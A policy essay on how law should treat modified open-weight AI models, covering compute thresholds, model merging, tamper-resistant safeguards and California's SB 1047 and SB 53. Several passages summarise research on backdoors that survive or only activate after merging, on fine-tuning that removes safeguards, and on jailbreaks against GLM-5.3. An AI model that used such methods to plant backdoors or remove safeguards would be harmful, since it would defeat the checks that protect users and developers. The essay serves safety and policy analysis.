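Davidson and colleagues estimated the gains from published results, not from experiments of their own. Each estimate relies on benchmarks that suited the technique, so a gain of five on one test does not mean a model five times "bigger" in general. Many of the techniques, such as better prompts, web access and software that lets a model work in several steps, don't change the weights. A user can apply them to an unmodified copy of the model, so a rule about republished weights would not cover those gains, whatever threshold it used.

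Later work on reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, gives cleaner figures for changes to the weights. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked problems, which took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. The score on AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics competition, rose from 26.7% to 56.7%, or from eight problems to seventeen. If the chips ran at 40% of their top speed, the run took about 10^19 FLOP, around 0.0003% of the compute used to train the original model. Part of the improvement came from making the model reason for longer before answering, and the worked solutions came from Google's Gemini, so the gain also depended partly on Google's compute.

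DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made a similar improvement at a much larger scale. It built DeepSeek-R1 by training its existing model, V3, to reason, and the AIME 2024 score went from 39.2% to 79.8%. DeepSeek reported about 147,000 chip-hours for this work, against 2.79 million for V3. If another company had done the same with V3's public weights, it would have added roughly 5% to the original compute, less than a sixth of what makes a modifier a provider under the EU guidelines. (Chip-hours only approximate FLOP, but the margin is wide.)

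Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) argues that techniques applied after the main training can make a model more capable without a matching increase in compute. Cohere is an AI developer with an interest in the question, but its examples are sound. In one, Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a model more than 20 times its size.

GLM-5.3 may be the most important recent case. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai built it from the same base as its previous model, GLM-5.2, and attributed every gain to post-training, the work done after a model's main training run. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software vulnerabilities. Vonk reports results from Anthropic's own tests comparing GLM-5.3 with Claude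 Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had chosen not to release publicly because of its hacking ability.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a complete attack on a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine | Not given | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Taking full control of open-source programs, 100 tasks | 0% | 4% | 6% |

Four successes in 100 are too few to support a strong conclusion, though Anthropic considers the move from zero to have crossed a threshold. The comparison with Mythos Preview is harder to dismiss, because the gap of six attempts in 410 could be due to chance.

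Z.ai is the original developer, so GLM-5.3 is not a derivative by an outsider. But GLM-5.2's weights were public under a permissive licence, and any company with the skill and the money could have done the same training. It is unclear whether that training would have stayed under a third of the original compute, because post-training no longer takes a negligible amount. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it indicated that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) had taken about as much compute as the model's original training. A compute test would catch an outsider who worked on that scale, but it misses improvements that take much less compute, such as s1 and R1.

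Researchers also dispute how much of this capability is new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, gave reasoning models and the original models they were trained from many attempts at each problem. The reasoning models did better with one attempt, but with enough attempts the original models solved as many problems or more. On this evidence, the extra training mostly made models reliable at things they could already do occasionally. If so, an original developer can discover much of what a modifier will later bring out by testing its model thoroughly, with many attempts per task. The modifications are still a concern, because raising a skill's success rate from one in 200 to one in two can make it useful where it was previously too unreliable for most purposes.

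### Averaging and adding weights

Compute is an even poorer guide to the effect on a model with merging than with any of these techniques, because merging can produce a new model without training. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) averaged several versions of an image model fine-tuned with different settings, and the average was often more accurate than the best single version.

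Task arithmetic, which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, works with the changes that fine-tuning makes. Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights leaves a list of differences, called a task vector:

task vector = fine-tuned weights − base weights

merged weights = base weights + λ × (sum of the task vectors)

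The number λ sets how strongly to apply the changes. A model with only three weights might have two fine-tuned versions, one with safety training and one trained for mathematics with no attention to safety.

| Model | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Safety-trained version | 1.4 | 2.0 | −1.2 |
| Mathematics version | 1.0 | 1.6 | −0.8 |
| Equal average of the two versions | 1.2 | 1.8 | −1.0 |
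| Base plus both task vectors, λ = 1 | 1.4 | 1.6 | −1.0 |

The safety task vector is (0.4, 0, −0.2) and the mathematics one is (0, −0.4, 0.2). Averaging halves every change that only one version made, so weight 1 keeps half of its change from safety training. Task arithmetic keeps that change in full. Weight 3 returns to −1.0 under both methods because the two versions moved it by the same amount in opposite directions. If the model's refusals depended on weight 1, they would survive task arithmetic and perhaps weaken under averaging, but both merges would remove them if they depended on weight 3. A real model has billions of weights and nobody knows in advance which ones matter, so the only way to find out how a merge behaves is to test it.

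Merges can also have abilities that none of their parents had. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) combined a Japanese language model with two English mathematics models, each with 7 billion parameters. On mathematics problems in Japanese, the parents scored 9.6%, 18.4% and 30%, and the merge scored 52%. An automatic search chose the proportions by running and scoring many candidate merges, without training any of them.

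### What a merge inherits

Studies have found that merging can either weaken or preserve a model's safety training, as the small example would suggest. *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024) reports that when safety-trained models were merged with specialist ones, popular merging methods passed on both the specialists' skills and their lack of safety. Using safety examples as well as task examples to choose the proportions of the merge largely prevented the loss of safety. Few hobbyists would think to do that, since they usually merge models to get a better benchmark score.

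Merging can also restore safety. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, started with versions of Llama 2 7B Chat that had become less safe after fine-tuning on ordinary tasks such as Chinese, Hindi, code and mathematics. They calculated a task vector for safety and added it back. Harmful answers fell from 18.6% to 5.1% for models fine-tuned with adapters, and from 9.2% to 1.5% for models with all their weights fine-tuned, and the models kept most of their task performance. Earlier, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic text and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, which cut the share of toxic output from 4.8% to 0.8%.

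The same split appears with backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. In *Here's a Free Lunch*, Arora, He and colleagues (2024) merged language models containing backdoors with other models of the same kind and found that the triggers mostly stopped working, probably because the other models diluted the changes behind them. But the people who planted those backdoors had not expected a merge. In *BadMerging*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) designed backdoors in image classifiers to survive merging, and one compromised parent was enough to compromise the merged model. In *From Purity to Peril*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) created parent models that each looked clean, with a backdoor that worked only after someone merged them.

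That last result comes from a laboratory attack, and there is no sign that anyone has used the attack on a public hub. It still means that legislators cannot safely exempt a merge just because all its parents passed their tests. The evidence shows only that safe parents make a safe merge more likely.

### Why a compute test misses merges

The hobbyist's merge in the earlier example would take an ordinary computer only minutes. A legislator could not plausibly set the threshold at a fraction low enough to include this merge but high enough to exclude anything else. Setting it at zero would include every conversion to a different file format.

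Merges also make it unclear which compute total the fraction should use as its denominator. A fine-tuned model has one parent, so there is a single figure for the original compute, even if it is unknown, but a merge has two or more parents. If they share a base model, adding their totals counts the base's training more than once. If the denominator is the shared base's compute alone, the training each parent received afterwards must either count as part of the modification or be left out of the calculation.

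Suppose two companies continue training the same base model, one on law and one on chemistry, and each adds 30% to the original compute. A hobbyist then merges the two results. The merged model combines new training equal to 60% of the original compute, but all three publishers are below the one-third threshold. A rule could count the added training of all the parents together, but the duty would then fall on the hobbyist, who has the least money and information of the three.

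The parent models may also have different licences. One might be permissive while another forbids commercial use or requires a notice, and it's seldom obvious which conditions apply to an average of the two. The legal duties attached to each parent can differ too. One may come from an EU provider with full technical documentation, and another from an anonymous user who wrote none. If an authority wanted a risk assessment of the merge, the hobbyist who made it would have to reconstruct the history of both.

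In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern about open models in general. Many stages of modification, often in several countries, make it easier for one participant to introduce harmful behaviour and harder to establish who is accountable for it.

### Safeguards that survive modification

If the people who modify models are too numerous and too poorly informed to be given the duty, the obvious alternative is to require the original developer to build safeguards that still work after the model is modified. How reasonable that is depends on whether such safeguards exist. Casper and colleagues accept that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning and data, so the practical aim is to make this so expensive that few people do it.

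One approach is for the developer to train the finished model to resist later fine-tuning. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, trained Llama 3 8B Instruct against simulated attacks to stop fine-tuning from restoring dangerous knowledge. Their safeguard resisted hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning, while earlier ones had failed almost immediately. A step is one adjustment of the weights, made after a small batch of examples. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined this method and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, and found that small changes to the attack, some as minor as a different random seed, often defeated the protection. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested a range of "unlearning" methods,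 which are meant to delete knowledge from a trained model. Fine-tuning reversed the best of them within 16 steps.

Filtering the training data has done better, because modifying a model can't uncover what it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the data and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models knew far less about the subject and were no worse at anything else the researchers measured. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could. The filtering used less than 1% of the training compute, but Casper and colleagues note that it also discarded many harmless documents.

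From the studies so far, Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering gives durable protection when it removes a whole scientific or engineering field, but not when it targets some narrower scientific topics or simple tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to answer harmful requests. They leave the question open for hacking, because attacking software takes much the same knowledge as defending it. An attempt to apply filtering to OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss was ineffective. Casper and colleagues suspect that implementation details matter a great deal, but developers publish too little about their filtering for anyone to compare them.

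Even where filtering works, it has limits that affect what a law could require. The models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, so a search tool would bypass part of the protection. Filtering also has to happen before training, so a law requiring it for models already trained would in effect ban their release.

The amount of fine-tuning in these tests is also tiny compared with what the one-third rule allows. The *Deep Ignorance* models had trained on about 550 billion tokens, and the longest attack used 300 million, or about 0.05% of that. The company in the earlier example continues training its model on 15 trillion tokens, 50,000 times as many as in that attack, and still falls below the threshold. If only 0.002% of its new data concerned biological threats, that would be 300 million tokens on the subject. The company could unintentionally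 put back what the original developer had left out, and it would not have to test for it. No one has tested a filtered model against training on that scale, and a bigger model may learn more from the same text.

An original developer can test how dangerous a modified version of its model could become. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, from August 2025, describes how OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss. OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It trained the biology version on tasks related to creating threats, with access to a web browser, and the cybersecurity version on hacking competitions. Both versions still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. In biology, gpt-oss might slightly increase the capabilities already available from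 other open-weight models.

Large developers could realistically be required to run this kind of test, because they already have the data, staff and chips. Regulators would have learned much more about gpt-oss from it than from a test of the original model alone. But the result depends on how good the developer's attempt is, and someone modifying the same weights a year later with a better training method could make the model more capable than the test showed.

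### How much risk derivatives add

These experiments show what a modifier could do, but most modifiers aren't trying to disable safeguards. A large share of derivatives are quantised copies, and many others are fine-tuned for a language, a writing style or a company's document formats. Casper and colleagues count "thousands" of text models that were fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Wei and colleagues found about 750,000 models with a recorded parent on Hugging Face, so even 7,500 unsafe ones would be only 1%. Accidental losses of safety, like those in the Alpaca experiment, would add to that number, but no one has tested enough ordinary derivatives to say by how much.

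Most of the documented harm from modified open models involves images. Modified versions of open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to Casper and colleagues. These modifications cost very little. There is much less evidence of harm from modified text models. Researchers have found versions fine-tuned for malicious tasks, but investigators have rarely traced a real attack or injury to one. This may be partly because tracing is hard. An illegal image is evidence in itself, but a phishing email or a piece of malware may not show which model helped to write it, and the attacker can run the model on a private machine.

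Nathan Lambert, a researcher who follows open models closely, has argued that people exaggerate the danger from capable ones. In the autumn, he wrote that there was little public evidence of much change more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released. After a wave of critical software vulnerabilities came to light in late October, Lambert (2026) returned to the claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. He admitted to being nervous but largely stood by the claim, partly because an attack requires more than a software flaw. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could copy files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox, but an attacker would still have to get victims to the site.

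Lambert's argument concerns the original GLM-5.3. If the model turns out to have caused damage, that would be weak evidence about derivatives unless the attackers had needed to modify it, and they may not have. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in the comparison, but if the figures are roughly right, an attacker gains little from paying $1,200 to remove the safeguards.

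The added risk from a derivative therefore depends heavily on its base model. The added risk is small if the base already answers most dangerous requests, or if it lacks the ability to help with them even after hostile fine-tuning, as OpenAI found with gpt-oss. It is largest for a highly capable model whose developer put real effort into safeguards, because those safeguards are then the main barrier to harmful use. A modification to such a model that takes little compute can add more risk than one to a weaker model that takes much more, so the compute used would not show which modification added more risk.

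## California's SB 1047 and the original developer's duty for derivatives

Under the EU rule, probably nobody is responsible for a small modification. California's Senate Bill 1047 is still the most detailed attempt to make the original developer responsible for derivatives. Senator Scott Wiener's bill would have required whoever trained a very large model to take reasonable care over the versions other people made from it, unless a modifier did enough new training to take over the duty. The two houses passed it on 28 and 29 August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. A narrower successor, SB 53, became law in 2025.

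### Which models the bill covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models". A model trained from scratch was covered if its training compute exceeded a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. When the legislature was considering the bill, the most advanced models had used about a tenth of that threshold.

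The example base model meets the first condition because its training run uses 1.2×10^26 FLOP. It also meets the second, because the run would cost about $250 million. This estimate assumes Nvidia H100 chips rented at $3 an hour and running at 40% of their top speed, which perform about 4.8×10^17 operations per dollar.

The bill covered only "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from serious crimes that an AI commits with little human supervision; and other harms of similar gravity. Offensive jokes or ordinary phishing emails written by a derivative did not count.

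### Four kinds of derivative

The bill defined a "covered model derivative" as any of four things, all of them copies of a covered model:

- **"An unmodified copy".** Anyone who downloads the original files has a derivative, even without changing them.
- **A copy with modifications "unrelated to fine-tuning".** The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights by exposing the model to more data. Quantisation adds no data, and neither does editing the weights directly to suppress refusals, so both belong here.
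- **A copy fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 FLOP.** The final text also contained a confusing condition about cost.
- **A copy "combined with other software".** This includes an agent or chatbot built around the model. It probably includes merges as well, because the bill elsewhere refers to "other software, including other models".

SB 1047 set a compute limit only for fine-tuning. A merged or directly edited model remained a derivative however much its behaviour changed, so the bill covered modifications that a compute test does not capture. It was less well suited to adapters, because an adapter uploaded alone is not a copy of a covered model.

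The cost condition was almost certainly a drafting mistake. The final text describes a copy fine-tuned with compute "not exceeding" 3×10^25 FLOP, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Read literally, this makes a fine-tuned copy a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. The student's run would cost about $100, so the student's model would not be a derivative. A run of 3.5×10^25 FLOP that cost $9 million would produce neither a fine-tuned derivative, because it used too much compute, nor a new covered model, because it cost too little.

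The sponsors plainly intended something else. Their *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defines a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model. A court could have reached the same result by treating the FLOP and dollar figures as one combined limit that the fine-tuning must not exceed, especially since the bill told courts to interpret it liberally. The original developer would also have had other duties concerning small fine-tunes, because it had to test for the risks of later modification, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning of any size. Still, the mistake would have given a developer's lawyers an argument in the cases where cheap fine-tuning had removed a model's safeguards.

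### Where responsibility passed to the modifier

Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, created a new covered model. Whoever did the fine-tuning became its developer and owed the full set of duties. Below either figure, the modifier owed nothing and the original developer remained responsible, as Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, explains. (Zvi Mowshowitz writes about AI and supported the bill.)

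Before training, the original developer had to describe how its tests would address the possibility that someone might use the model to create another covered model in a dangerous way. It therefore had to consider large modifications like the company's in advance, but once the company had made its model, the company had the continuing duties for that model.

A fixed amount is easier to apply than a fraction. In California, the company would have needed to know only its own compute, its own costs, and whether the base was a covered model, while in the EU it needs to know the base model's exact compute.

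California's fixed FLOP threshold was also stricter than the EU's one-third threshold for any covered model trained from scratch, because a third of 10^26 FLOP is 3.3×10^25. The gap widens as models grow. For a base model trained with 10^27 FLOP, the EU threshold is 3.3×10^26, eleven times California's. The European Commission objects that fixed thresholds are stricter for people who modify large models, but that objection is weaker here because 3×10^25 FLOP would cost about $62 million at the H100 price above, and anyone spending that much can afford to test the result.

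The bill adjusted the $10 million figure for inflation but not for falling chip prices, so $10 million would have bought more compute each year. Mowshowitz expected 3×10^25 FLOP to cost less than that by January 2027, after which only the dollar figure would have mattered. At $3 an hour for an H100, that date looks too early, though newer chips do more per dollar. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the FLOP figures every year, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar figures. The original developer's share of responsibility would therefore have tended to grow as compute became cheaper.

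### How the drafts moved the line

The line moved three times in the summer of 2024. FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation, gives the dates of the amendments.

| Version | When the modifier became responsible | Line for the example base model |
|---|---|---|
| Before June | Never | None |
| 5 June | Fine-tuning with more than 25% of the original compute | 3×10^25 FLOP |
| 20 June | Fine-tuning with at least 3×10^25 FLOP | 3×10^25 FLOP |
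| 19 August | The same, at a cost of more than $10 million | 3×10^25 FLOP and $10 million |

The earliest version of the bill set no limit on how much a model could be changed and still count as a derivative. If a company had trained an open model for ten times as long as its original developer had, the result would still have been a derivative. The original developer could have been liable for what was effectively the company's model, while the company would have escaped most of the duties.

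The 25% rule fixed this. Mowshowitz had proposed nearly the same rule in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, arguing that whoever did most of the work should bear the consequences. The June draft also required developers of open models to give modifiers enough information to work out whether they had passed the 25% threshold. In practice, that meant disclosing the original model's training compute. The EU's one-third rule depends on the same information but doesn't require developers to disclose it.

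Two weeks later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replaced the fraction with a fixed amount, and the disclosure duty disappeared. The change made little difference for the smallest covered models, since 25% of 10^26 FLOP is 2.5×10^25, close to the new amount. In its bill analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), the committee noted that the original developer would have to guarantee the model's safety through fine-tuning of up to nearly a third of the original compute, and doubted that this was possible. According to leaked figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI's documentation indicated that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is one token for every 65 million in the original training.

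The committee had identified the weakness in every compute-based threshold a year before the EU adopted one. It kept the threshold but let a regulator change it from 2027, when there might be better evidence of how much fine-tuning makes a safe model dangerous. Lowering the threshold would not have solved the problem, because any threshold high enough to exclude ordinary users would also have excluded the modifications that remove safeguards. It would also have moved responsibility to people with less money and less information.

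The August amendments were meant to reassure people who fine-tune open models. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* describes the $10 million minimum as permanent, so that no agency could ever impose duties on smaller fine-tuning runs. Its author, Nathan Calvin, worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The amendments also made clear that a modifier had to use the whole threshold amount itself before the duties applied. Someone who downloads an open model may not know how much fine-tuning others have already done, so without this change, a small addition might have pushed them over the threshold.

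Several modifiers could also each stay below the threshold. Calvin expected ordinary legal principles to stop people from deliberately splitting up a training run, and the bill's definition of a "person" included a group acting in concert. It would not have covered strangers working one after another. Ten of them could each have added 2×10^25 FLOP, more in total than the example base model's original training, and the original developer would still have been responsible for the result. Under the EU rule, nobody would be responsible for it. Neither outcome is satisfactory, but California's is harder to defend because it would have put the duty on a firm that did less than half the training and may never have heard of the model.

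### What the original developer owed

The bill required the developer to write a safety and security protocol before training, follow it, publish a redacted version and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor each year. Some of the developer's duties covered only the copies it controlled, while others covered every derivative.

| Duty | Versions it covered |
|---|---|
| Protect against theft, misuse and unsafe modification | The model and the derivatives the developer controlled |
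| Be able to shut everything down promptly | The model and the derivatives the developer controlled |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | The model and the derivatives the developer controlled |
| Test for unreasonable risk of critical harm, allowing for later modification | The model and all derivatives |
| Take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place | The model and all derivatives |
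| Take reasonable care that harmful actions can be traced to the model | The model and all derivatives |
| Not release the model if the risk is unreasonable | The model and all derivatives |

For an open-weight developer, almost all of this work came before release. It had to examine how fine-tuning might change the model, decide whether the danger was acceptable, and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. OpenAI's hostile fine-tuning of gpt-oss in 2025 is a good example of how such a test could work. After release, the developer had to reassess its procedures every year, but it did not have to test or file a separate statement for each new derivative on Hugging Face, which had no duties itself.

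Reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law, is the care that a reasonable person would take in the same situation. To decide whether a developer had taken it, a court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors would have been conclusive.

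Under the bill, only the state's attorney general could enforce these duties in court. Fines could reach 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or about $25 million and $75 million for the example base model, plus any damages. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) explains that fines required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, though a court could order a developer to fix an unreasonable risk before it caused harm.

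The bill would have voided any contract term that shifted liability for a violation to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products, so a developer could not have used its licence to make downloaders pay for a violation. It could still have set conditions on how people used its model. In Europe, by contrast, Orrick advises providers to seek indemnities from modifiers.

### Shutting down copies

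The shutdown duty alarmed open-source developers more than any other part of the bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the March version, describes it as a "kill switch" for a covered model, including all copies and derivatives on all computers. If the duty covered downloaded copies, open-weight developers could not have complied.

The June amendments removed the problem in two steps. The first limited the duty to machines in the custody or control of the developer or of a computing cluster's operator. It also made a concession to open models, which MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* summarises as an exception for models released under a standard licence, meaning one that the licensor did not grant case by case or negotiate separately. The California Chamber of Commerce still found the wording hard to interpret. In the second step,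 the Assembly committee replaced it with a plainer rule that covered only derivatives "controlled by a developer". The final bill applied the same limit to the covered model itself.

After these changes, the claim that SB 1047 required a kill switch in open models was wrong. But the concession weakened safety, as Mowshowitz points out. If an open-weight model turned out to be dangerous, its developer could have shut down only the copies on its own machines. The duty to report incidents also covered only those copies, so safety under the bill depended on the decision to release the weights.

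### The four publishers under the bill

| Publisher | Compute and approximate cost | The modifier's duties | Who answers for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student | 4.8×10^19 FLOP, $100 | None | The original developer |
| The hobbyist | About 10^12 FLOP, practically nothing | None | The original developer |
| The company | 3.6×10^25 FLOP, $75 million | All the duties of a developer | The company |
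| The rival | 6×10^23 FLOP, $1.25 million | None | Nobody |

The student and the hobbyist owe nothing in either jurisdiction. The difference is that California would have made the original developer consider their modifications before release, and pay if it had been careless and one of them led to a catastrophe. (For the student, this assumes that a court would have repaired the clause about cost.)

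The company's 15 trillion tokens of additional training fall between the two thresholds for this base model, which are 12.5 trillion tokens under SB 1047 and 16.7 trillion in the EU. The company therefore has no duties in the EU if it can work out the base model's compute. Under SB 1047, it would have been 20% above the threshold whatever the original developer disclosed.

California's threshold would have been as easy to avoid as the EU's. If the company had stopped at 12.4 trillion tokens, it would have had no duties under the bill, and the original developer would have been responsible for about $60 million of the company's training. The Assembly committee's doubt was justified on this point, because an original developer can try removing its own model's safeguards but cannot realistically simulate what a well-funded company might do with trillions of tokens of private data.

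The rival that distilled the base model would have fared better under SB 1047 than in Europe, where it would probably owe the ordinary duties for a new model. Its distilled model contains no copied weights, so it would not have been a derivative, and it is far too small to have been a covered model, even counting the compute used to generate its training data. To bring a case, the attorney general would have had to argue that releasing the base model had materially enabled any harm the distilled model caused.

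### Can a developer answer for public weights?

Opponents of the bill objected that nobody can guarantee what others will do with a published model. The California Chamber of Commerce, quoted by the Assembly committee, argued that liability should rest with the person who intends harm, because a developer cannot foresee or block every use. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group quoted by the Senate committee, complained that developers would have to guard against every conceivable harm by third parties. Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* argues that the duty to prevent downstream modifications would make large open-source models hard to develop or use in California.

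The final text required developers to take reasonable care, not to guarantee safety. Earlier drafts had asked for "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, but the August amendments changed this because, as Calvin explains, models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. The duty to prevent unsafe modification was a security measure for the developer's own systems and did not require the developer to stop people from modifying downloaded copies.

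The sponsors also replied that the developer would be liable only for the harm its model had added. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that the developer's own conduct had not caused or materially enabled. In their summary, the sponsors said they expected judges to ask whether the malicious actor could have caused the harm without the model.

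Suppose someone uses the student's model, which no longer refuses dangerous requests, to help make a biological weapon that kills many people. To win a fine, the attorney general would have had to prove that the model provided help not readily available elsewhere, that publishing the original weights materially enabled the attack, and that the original developer failed to take reasonable care. The developer would have had a strong defence if it had tried the same kind of fine-tuning before release and found that the fine-tuned model added little to what an ordinary person could already learn.

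The common argument that another open model already offers the same capability, which OpenAI made for gpt-oss, might not have worked under SB 1047. The bill's exception for public information did not count information from other covered models, so a developer could not have claimed it by pointing to an equally dangerous covered model that was freely available. The developer might still have argued that its own release made no difference, and a court would have had to decide whether that was enough.

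The sponsors answered the charge that the bill demanded the impossible, but they were less convincing on whether it would have stopped some open releases. The bill prohibited publishing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause critical harm. Since cheap fine-tuning removes most safeguards, a court might well have decided that the only reasonable precaution for a sufficiently dangerous model was to keep its weights private. A developer of a closed model with the same abilities could have relied on safeguards that users cannot remove.

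Mowshowitz accepts this consequence. He argues that if any fine-tuning ended the developer's responsibility, there would be no real rules for open models, because developers could add safeguards that are trivial to undo. That seems right, and it is the strongest reason for a duty on the original developer. But supporters and opponents were then disagreeing about whether some models are too dangerous to publish, and the bill did not say how much added risk was too much. Developers would have learned the limit from the attorney general and the courts, possibly after spending $100 million on training.

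### The veto

The companies the bill would have covered were divided. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave cautious support. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had proposed many of the August changes. Of these companies, Meta had the most at stake in the rules on derivatives because it developed the Llama models.

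In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Newsom (2024) objects to using cost and compute to decide which models to regulate. He warns that a law limited to the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised ones may be just as dangerous. He does not mention derivatives, fine-tuning or open weights.

The bill's text largely supports this criticism. It did not cover a small model trained from scratch, however capable, or the rival's distilled model. The state agency could not have extended coverage to them, because the bill itself set the $100 million minimum. But size did not matter for a modified copy of a covered model, and in that respect the bill went further than the EU's rule.

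Newsom also complains that the bill ignored whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data, and so imposed strict standards on even basic functions. Coverage didn't depend on use, but this is a weak criticism of rules for open weights. A developer that publishes weights cannot know where people will use them, and a rule based on the setting would apply to whoever deploys the model and leave the developer with nothing to do before release. In complaining about basic functions, Newsom also overlooks how narrowly the bill defined critical harm. A company using a covered model to summarise emails would have had no duties under the bill unless it had trained the model itself.

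Newsom's last objection is that the bill lacked a basis in evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities are developing. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, Wiener called any such suggestion "patently absurd" and said he would have welcomed the governor's input while the text could still be changed. Leading researchers had helped to write the bill, and a threshold for testing untested models has to be partly a guess. But Newsom had a better case than he made about the line between original developer and modifier. The Assembly committee had compared 3×10^25 FLOP with the evidence on fine-tuning and found "a clear disconnect". It proposed letting a regulator revise the number later, but the August amendments fixed the $10 million minimum in the statute, so the regulator could never have made someone like the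 student responsible for removing a model's safeguards, whatever the evidence showed.

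## Exemptions for universities, hobbyists and small companies

SB 1047 applied to developers based on what their models cost to train, regardless of the developer's size. The law that replaced it, SB 53, puts most of its duties on companies with large revenues. New York's RAISE Act exempts universities, and the EU's AI Act has lighter requirements for developers who publish under an open-source licence. For someone who modifies an open model, though, these exemptions matter less than the definition of a developer, which already excludes nearly everyone who did not train the base model.

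### California's revenue line

SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to the frontier developers who train them. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

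| Duty | Who owes it |
|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model | Every frontier developer |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Every frontier developer |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer |
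| Write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers |
| Add summaries of risk assessments to the transparency report | Large frontier developers |
| Send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally | Large frontier developers |

The basic transparency report lists the developer's website and a way to get in touch, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on them. A model card with the same information is enough. The Act's fines, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that never wrote its report would not owe them.

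An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a controlling owner with it, whether directly or through intermediaries. If Alibaba used a subsidiary to train a model, Alibaba's revenue would therefore count too. A customer or minority investor is not an affiliate unless it has control, a term the Act does not define.

Revenue is an odd measure of size in this industry. A start-up could raise several billion dollars and spend it all on training without earning any revenue, and it would still count as small. A big research university can take in far more than $500 million a year from tuition, grants and hospitals. SB 53 has no exemption for universities, so one that trained a frontier model might have the same duties as Google. Revenue is easier to check than training compute, though, because outsiders can look it up for any listed company, while they usually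 have to take a developer's word for its compute.

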